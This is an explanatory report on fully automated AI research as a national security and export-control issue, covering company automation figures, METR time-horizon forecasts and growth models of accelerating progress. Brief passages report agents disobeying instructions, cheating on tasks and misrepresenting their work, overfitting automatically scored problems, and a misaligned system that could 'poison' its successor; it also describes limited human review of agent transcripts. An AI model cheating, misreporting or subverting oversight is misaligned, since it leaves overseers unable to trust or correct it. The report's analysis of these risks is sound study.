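# Fully Automated AI Research as a National Security and Export-Control Concern

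## What is fully automated AI research, and why is it a security question?

Fully automated AI research means AI systems doing all the work of producing new AI systems: choosing research questions, writing code, running experiments, and training and testing the next model. No developer has achieved this. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies that build the most capable models, already give much of this work to their own systems, and some executives and analysts in the United States think the rest could be automated within a few years. Some of them argue that the US should keep advanced AI chips away from China while it still can, because the first country to fully automate AI research might gain a lead that rivals could never close.

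The use of AI to build better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from Rhodium Group, a firm that studies the Chinese economy, treats it as a spectrum. The spectrum runs from ordinary jobs that laboratories have given to AI for years, such as writing code and optimising chip operations, to "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention. Rhodium judges that full RSI is not yet possible but may be near. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for this far end. Two companies can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun and both be right. It is more useful to apply the term to the whole spectrum and call the far end "full automation".

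### The stages of the work

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It divides AI research by the two main jobs at a leading company. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. The report ranks the tasks roughly from easiest to hardest to automate: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership.

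Choosing ideas is near the top of that ladder, though models can already propose experiments. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Under full automation, no person would do either. The system would decide which problems matter, how much computing time each one gets and when to abandon a line of work.

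Coding has been automated much more. Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review code written by the company's model, Claude. This is still partial automation, no matter how much of the code Claude writes, because a person sets the goal and does the final check.

An experiment in AI research is often a small training run that tests a change to the method. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a miniature version of this work. Claude gets code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The goal and the measure of success are fixed before it starts. A fully automated laboratory would have to set its own goals and measures, and interpret unexpected results.

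The full-scale training run comes next and can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). AI already helps to prepare and repair such runs. One company employee who attended the CSET workshop was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models. At Anthropic, an engineer had Claude investigate a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. With full automation, AI would also make the larger decisions about which data to use, what to train and when the model is finished.

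Testing covers what a model can do and whether it is safe to use. Developers use language models at massive scale to grade the output of other models, a task that once took human judgement. As long as people choose the tests and read the results, they keep some check on the next system. If AI took over those tasks too, AI systems would vet their own successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a system with goals its developers did not intend could then "poison" the development of the next one, a danger that would exist even if only one country were building AI.

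The boundary of AI research is partly a matter of definition. Toner and colleagues include better hardware when it improves AI, but treat fundraising, hiring and buying chips as separate functions. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. A company could therefore automate all of its research on algorithms, data and training while people continued to build its data centers.

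Going from nearly full to full automation is a large step, because any work left to people limits the speed of the whole process. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old pace, the whole process would run at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into a version of it, because human review became the bottleneck once Claude produced so much more code. Anthropic expects that if AI systems took over every step, the pace would depend entirely on the supply of computing power, or on how quickly the systems found ways to use it better.

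### Compute and the controls on it

Computing power, or "compute", comes mainly from specialised AI chips in large data centers. Developers use it to train and run models. An automated researcher is a running model, so a developer with more chips can run more of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and if running costs are similar to today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

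The remaining use, testing research ideas, is easy to overlook. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared that figure with DeepSeek's reported stock of 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. He wrote that companies own far more chips than their best-known models needed because they use the rest for research and for larger models that are not ready yet.

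Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A thief who copied an automated researcher's weights would get the researcher but not the compute to run a million copies of it. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers.

The US restricts chips through export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls for technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that a subsidiary outside China still needs a licence if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Licences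 can carry conditions. For example, terms published in the Federal Register (2026) in January require an independent laboratory to confirm the technical capabilities of each shipment before it leaves the US.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* indicates that a listing can extend the licence requirement to every item the export rules cover. In November 2026 Commerce listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers. Such customers may never possess a chip, since they can rent time on one in a foreign data center. BIS (2026) addressed this remote access in a rule the same month.

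### From Good's machine to the chip debate

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

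The argument has changed since I. J. Good made it. Good's machine beats people at everything, whereas a system that automates AI research need only do AI research well and could be mediocre elsewhere. Good also wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Much of the present dispute is about whether it would, because each improvement may take more effort to find than the one before, and better researchers might only offset the difficulty. For export controls, the relevant comparison is between countries, rather than between machines and humanity as in Good's argument.

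Amodei's essay made that comparison in late January 2025, days after DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that came close to US ones. The US was already restricting chip exports to China; ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* dates the first of the Biden administration's rules to October 2022. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. If China could get those chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and capital to military uses. If it could not, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, Amodei wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", though the essay did not claim that this was likely.

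The idea took time to reach governments. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that automating AI research became increasingly central among AI insiders that year but was "largely absent from policy conversations". By September 2026, Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, were calling for preparations at the highest levels of government. Official vocabulary has also shifted. When BIS announced its November rule, it referred to "super intelligence" chips, but it gave the familiar reason of stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions and did not mention automated research.

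### Four claims

Spelled out, the argument for withholding chips on these grounds runs through four claims:

1. Full automation of AI research is near.
2. It would make AI progress accelerate.
3. Compute would determine who gains most.
4. The resulting lead would become national power.

How soon AI research could be fully automated matters for export controls. If full automation were decades away, Chinese firms might well build a competitive chip industry before it arrived, and today's controls would have encouraged them to do so. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they take seriously the possibility of full automation on a similar timescale.

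Accelerating progress would turn a small lead into a large one. Better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces even better systems. At a steady pace, a country six months behind has missed little, but if progress accelerates, those six months could contain what would now be years of progress. The experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off. They broadly agreed, however, that explosive progress was possible and could begin in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the company's systems started to act in the outside world.

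The claim about compute seems the most natural of the four, since the supply of chips would determine how many automated researchers there were and how many experiments they could run. The claim is weaker if a follower can get the results without doing the research, by reading published work, stealing weights or training its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). Chips would then be only one of several things to guard.

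A state would then have to turn better AI into power. Chan and colleagues think a state could use it to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, large enough to prevail whatever its rivals did, for example in cyberspace. Some of the CSET workshop's participants thought it obvious that systems so good at AI research would be good at much else. Others expected a delay while the systems gathered data and learned by trial and error in each new field, which would give governments, including rival ones, time to respond.

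The argument depends on all four claims, so its probability falls quickly as they are combined. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about 41%. That may be enough to justify a policy meant to prevent a permanent loss of standing, since people insure against much less likely things. But a government that accepted all four claims would still have to show that controls keep compute out of Chinese hands without unacceptable drawbacks. It might also want controls even if it rejected the argument, for instance to avoid equipping the Chinese military with today's AI.

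### Turning point or gradual change

Rhodium Group divides the American debate by whether full automation gives the frontrunner a decisive lead or takes effect gradually.

Anthropic and many "tech hawks" expect the turning point. According to Rhodium, they believe that full automation may be months away, that the US has a limited window to use its lead in compute, and that any delay in tightening controls risks handing that lead to China. Amodei's reasons for supporting export controls have broadened since the DeepSeek essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and reaffirms an earlier plan to work with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls, which in 2025 were a way to make a lead last, are now also a way to make it possible for the US to slow down, since by Rhodium's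 reading of the argument it can pace itself only if China slows down in parallel.

Rhodium places Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in the other camp, along with other technology figures who see self-improvement as one more step in the normal course of AI development. They see no closing window, and they worry more that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner and lose the US the chance to keep Chinese developers dependent on American compute. Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the developers who would go without them. Rhodium's title refers to what each party gives up for its theory. The hawks forgo revenue from China and some of their own speed, the doves forgo tighter controls, and Beijing tries to do without American chips.

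Each of these positions combines beliefs that a person can hold separately. Someone can expect an abrupt turning point and doubt that any control will hold, or expect gradual change and still not want to sell China the chips. Events may not settle the disagreement in time. Toner and colleagues found that people on both sides could fit the same evidence to their view. One side sees the rapid automation of coding as the start of a feedback loop, while the other sees it as quick progress on the tasks that were easiest to specify and check.

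## How close are developers to full automation?

Developers can now automate most of the coding in AI research and much of the experimental work, but none can automate all of the research. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026 and did none of it entirely alone. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and it is strongest for tasks that a computer can score. Those tasks are also the easiest to automate, because developers can train models on them.

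### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Automation is easiest to measure in code. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the coding agent Claude Code was released in February 2025. This figure covers only code that reached production, and the company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That output had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of only suggesting it.

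None of this measures research. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and ignores quality. When code is easier to produce, it also gets written for jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do them. No company would have assigned a person to that work for four years, so the fixes added a lot of code but saved far less than four years of labour.

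Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code (Kwa 2026). Every economic model in the analysis gave a gain of more than 2x from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree, and the result assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by mid-2026.

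Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model that spring, as with no AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Such self-reports can be wrong. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes a 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI while believing it had sped them up. The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR could not finish a follow-up, partly because developers refused to work without AI, which left it without a usable control group. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for basing a safety argument on an earlier staff survey, objecting to its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own survey that month found a median self-reported gain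 of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work, and 3 times in speed. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, which METR (2026) suggests may be because they had the earlier trial in mind.

Even an accurate figure for individual productivity doesn't show how much faster the company as a whole is progressing. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough. Redwood reads the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eightfold. So if the staff's fourfold estimate was right, Anthropic's progress could have been anywhere from barely faster to almost twice as fast, depending on which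 of these estimates is correct.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure automation itself. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of task on the scale. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. It led less than 1% of the work in February and about 26% in August. It was at least a collaborator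 in more than 90% of the work.

A model that grades its own role may be too generous, but a constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than it would distort the rise from almost nothing. The cut-offs between categories matter more. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" once people stop steering and only supervise, so a modest improvement that moves many tasks over that line at once looks like a surge. Written records also capture code changes much better than conversations in which people decide to drop a project.

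Human supervision can also be limited. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer. The person who set a task may also read some of the agent's work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. Four agents running for six hours each count as three workdays, whether or not they produce as much as three people would in a day. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had grown as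 well.

OpenAI's figures on what the agents do are more useful for judging how close developers are to full automation. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the text that agents produce, though this measure would understate planning because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but over the last six months more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automated classifier could not determine.

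Google's public account is vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote the company as saying that it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

Both companies that report numbers have reasons to make them look large. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public this autumn, and investors are likely to value a laboratory that speeds itself up. Large numbers also support its case for legal speed limits. But the companies also have reasons to keep the numbers small, because fast automation invites regulation and can bring a company to thresholds in its own safety policy. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which put the central estimate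 just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR, which had access to both versions, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### METR's findings inside Anthropic

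METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until late October, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

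The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the multiple fell to 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

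METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but calls this a guess. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that METR could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders have few ways to check the rest. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

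A doubling of pace can still leave people with much of the work. By Amdahl's law, the pace would double if AI did half of the old work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed. Chan and Huamani report METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make major contributions, without human help, to the most important parts of model training. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that made them think this could change soon.

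### Time horizons and the date of mid-2028

Forecasts of full automation often start from another METR measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need, regardless of how long the model takes. METR times people on a set of tasks, or estimates their times, and records how often each model succeeds. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve of the chance of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the tasks come from software engineering, where success is clear and an agent can check its own work. It also reports that a January 2026 update increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

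Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. On these figures, the horizon doubled about every 3.2 months. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at four months, while Chan and colleagues put it at about three. Both put the earlier doubling time at seven months. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

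If that 16 hours is the starting point, in April 2026, and a working week is 40 hours, the three rates lead to quite different places:

| Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of June 2028 | When the horizon reaches three months of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 6,500 hours (over three years of work) | July 2027 |
| 4 months | about 1,450 hours (almost nine months) | December 2027 |
| 7 months | about 210 hours (five weeks) | March 2029 |

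Chan and colleagues' forecast of months-long research projects by mid-2028 depends on the recent pace of progress continuing, though it allows for some slowing. If progress fell back to its old rate, the forecast would be about nine months too early.

A model that fails half the time is a poor replacement for a researcher. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, taken from the same curve. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was only 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the model's 50% horizon, or about 3.4 doublings lower. If that ratio holds, requiring 80% reliability delays every date in the table by ten months at the fastest pace and almost two years at the slowest. Anthropic correctly points out that the trend has the same slope at 80%, but this does not remove the delay.

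The extrapolation also starts from a figure, Mythos Preview's 16 hours, that METR described as "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. Three months of work is about 30 times longer. A three-month software task with a clear test of success is still much easier to hand over to AI than three months of deciding what to research.

### Tests of research work

Models have surpassed people on well-defined experiments. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training. Comparisons between the models, and with the human researcher,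 are more reliable than the multiples themselves.

Models have also become good at reproducing other people's research. CORE-Bench tests whether they can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark, is closer to the core of AI development. It tests whether agents can do post-training, in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Chan and colleagues cite it, along with METR's time horizons and OpenAI's figures, as evidence that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

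Anthropic's April 2026 project on weaker models supervising stronger ones is the best example of AI doing something like real research. Researchers in this area measure how much of the gap a method recovers between the weak supervisor's score on its own and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. In the project, two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while Claude agents that shared their findings with one another recovered 97%.

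The agents worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of compute. That is cheap for a result of this quality, so the extra hours do not detract much from it. A more serious problem is that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. When a problem is scored automatically, agents can try a great many ideas and keep whatever raises the score, and some of those ideas will work only on that problem. A human team can make the same mistake, but it usually has fewer chances to.

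Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic reviewed sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems and found 129 moments where the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to each of those moments and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the human's or the model's suggestion was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat the human 64% of the time. Because Anthropic had picked moments where the human went wrong, it also ran the test on 127 moments where the human's next step was already strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

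Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They acknowledge that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

### Where models still fall short

GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks. Experienced researchers can complete them in hours or days. Debugging matters because a broken experiment often gives a plausible result, and a fully automated laboratory would build on it.

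Code that passes a project's tests may still be unusable, because passing tests is only part of what a maintainer looks for. In SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, a model receives a real codebase and a bug report, and any change that passes the project's tests counts as a success. Models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 paper by Whitfill, Wu and others whose title reports that many of the passing changes "would not be merged into main", the version of the code that a project uses.

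Unlike a good colleague, agents also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. An occasional lapse is tolerable when a person checks the results. Without that check, a small error rate on each task compounds over a long project. If an agent gets each of 50 dependent steps right 98% of the time, and nobody catches its errors, it gets all 50 right about 36% of the time.

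Benchmark scores still seem to overstate how useful the newest models are at work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though those two lead its index of general capability. The result bears only indirectly on the frontier laboratories, because Epoch researches and analyzes AI rather than training frontier models.

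### Forecasts

OpenAI is unusual in setting itself dates and reporting on whether it met them. In autumn 2025 it said that by September 2026 it would have an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now reports that it has met this goal, by its own measurements. Its next target is an automated researcher by March 2028. Meeting the first goal does not make the later date reliable, because the trend in time horizons had already put the intern's tasks within reach, whereas the researcher would presumably have to choose some of its own tasks.

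Other forecasts fall in the same range. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Anthropic expects that in 2027 AI could manage tasks that take a person weeks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic and Chan and colleagues both extrapolate from METR's time horizons and would both be wrong if that trend changed.

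People who use the tools expect something much more gradual. In the survey METR published in May, participants estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. They may be bad at forecasting exponential growth, but they see every day how much of their job the benchmarks leave out.

Full automation by March 2028 is possible, but only if research judgement improves about as fast as coding has, and there is much less evidence of that. A few years later seems more likely. Nothing published so far rules out a much longer wait, in which people still do the last tenth of the work for a decade.

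### The disagreement at CSET's workshop

The experts who met at CSET also disagreed about this remaining work. Those who expected progress to speed up thought AI would go on to automate the harder tasks, while those who expected it to level off thought people would become the bottleneck on those tasks.

Anthropic, which leans towards the faster view, accepts that humans are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends. It replies in part that models have failed at other subtle skills, such as explaining why a joke is funny, and later become good at them. It also argues that brilliant ideas matter less than people suppose. Ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good argument for expecting faster progress but a weaker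 one for expecting full automation, because somebody still has to decide which problems are worth fixing, and a poor decision about a large training run can waste months of compute.

Evidence about the tasks the two sides disagree on would be more useful than new coding benchmark records, which both sides expect. Anthropic's task categories and OpenAI's breakdown of agent use both separate deciding and designing from building and running, so either company could publish how much of the deciding and designing its models lead. If that share rose as the share for coding did, it would be strong evidence against the levelling-off view. The number of human interventions in long tasks would also help, provided the companies kept task difficulty constant.

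Spending figures are harder to distort. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research budgets among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, along with the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. Other proposed indicators include how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. A company that could replace its researchers would stop competing to hire them, regardless of what it said publicly. Toner and colleagues say the public currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies.

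Anthropic has already built a small version of the right test, in which its models' suggestions beat a researcher's strong decisions only about 20% of the time. It could repeat the test with each new model, using outside judges and fresh sessions. A rise towards 50% would mean models were acquiring the judgement that people still supply. If the figure stayed near 20% while coding scores kept climbing, full automation would be further off than the time horizons imply.

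## Would full automation make AI progress accelerate?

Full automation would very probably speed up AI progress, because a leading developer's research workforce would grow from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions. It is much less clear that progress would then keep accelerating by itself, which depends on whether better AI adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find. Current evidence suggests the two effects are fairly close to balanced, but the margin of error allows anything from a speed-up that soon fades to one that keeps accelerating.

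### The growth model

Most work on this question borrows an equation that economists use to describe how research produces new technology. Chan and colleagues write it like this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software quality, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. If this year's models need a third of the compute that equally good models needed last year, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
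- E is research labour, counted in effective researchers.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to extra labour. If λ is 1, twice the labour gives twice the speed. Below 1 it gives less, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same researchers, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, so a β of 1 halves it.

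With a fixed team of people, percentage growth therefore slows whenever β is above zero. Companies have offset this by hiring.

Under full automation, AI systems supply the research labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through extra labour and divides it by 2^β because new ideas become harder to find, so growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β.

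Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

The step from A to E is safest when A measures how efficiently a model runs. If the improvements instead make each model smarter, the equation also has to assume that effective labour grows in line with them, which Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this kind of calculation treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

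### Two worked examples

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averaging central estimates for three fields of AI research from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the compute needed for training. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months, after which a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

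Lowering λ to 0.8 and leaving β at about 1 reverses the result. Each doubling now takes 15% longer than the last.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| First doubling of A | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling of A | about two weeks | almost 14 months |
| Time for all nine | 17 months | over six years |
| Growth rate afterwards | 11 times today's | less than a third of today's |

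The 17-month figure is an illustration and would be a poor forecast. It assumes a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace 2.6-fold, whereas economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. Their data cannot separate λ from β well, and they hope only that the ratio is about right. With λ at 1 and the same r, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months. With λ at 1.40 but a first doubling of seven and a half months, which matches the rate of progress Ho and Whitfill use for language models, it takes about 29 months. Any of these timelines would still be extraordinary, so whether λ exceeds β matters far more than the exact date.

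The equation also stops making sense soon afterwards. In the first example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 19 months, at which point A is infinite, which nobody expects to happen. Month 17 is already nine tenths of the way to that point.

Even with r below 1, full automation could worry a rival, because r leaves out the jump in research labour when automation arrives. Suppose that jump made progress ten times faster overnight, which at λ = 0.8 would take about 18 times as much research labour. With r at 0.8, the pace would then decline, but it would take a little over two years to fall back to today's level. By then, A would have risen 100,000-fold, which is about six years of progress at the current rate.

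### Estimates of r

No one has observed a fully automated laboratory, so researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, and used existing estimates of how quickly software improved in each field. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

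The intervals around those values are wide. For language models, the central value is 1.89 and the 90% interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields both include 1, and the one for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a value of only 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are better because chess programs have had ratings for decades. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says their wider work on software shows that returns may be high enough for runaway growth, but is not conclusive.

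Paper counts are also a crude measure of effort. Residual connections, a design feature of most language models, came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the research that produced them.

Growing compute is a more serious problem. All these estimates come from years in which developers were rapidly adding chips, and some software improvements are worth much more at large scale. The Transformer is one, according to Chan and colleagues. Tadepalli cites an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. Without growth in compute, much of this "software progress" might never have appeared, and r for a fixed stock of chips would be lower than the historical figure.

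Ho and Whitfill's second method counts compute as one of the inputs. They estimate that between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold a year, while software efficiency across the field grew about threefold a year. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, inputs grew slightly faster than software and r is about 0.96. A further correction for experiments that need more compute would put all their estimates below 1, although Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results on how far labour can replace compute.

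Other errors make the estimates of r too low. OpenAI's researchers also draw on academic work, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and from better tools for agents.

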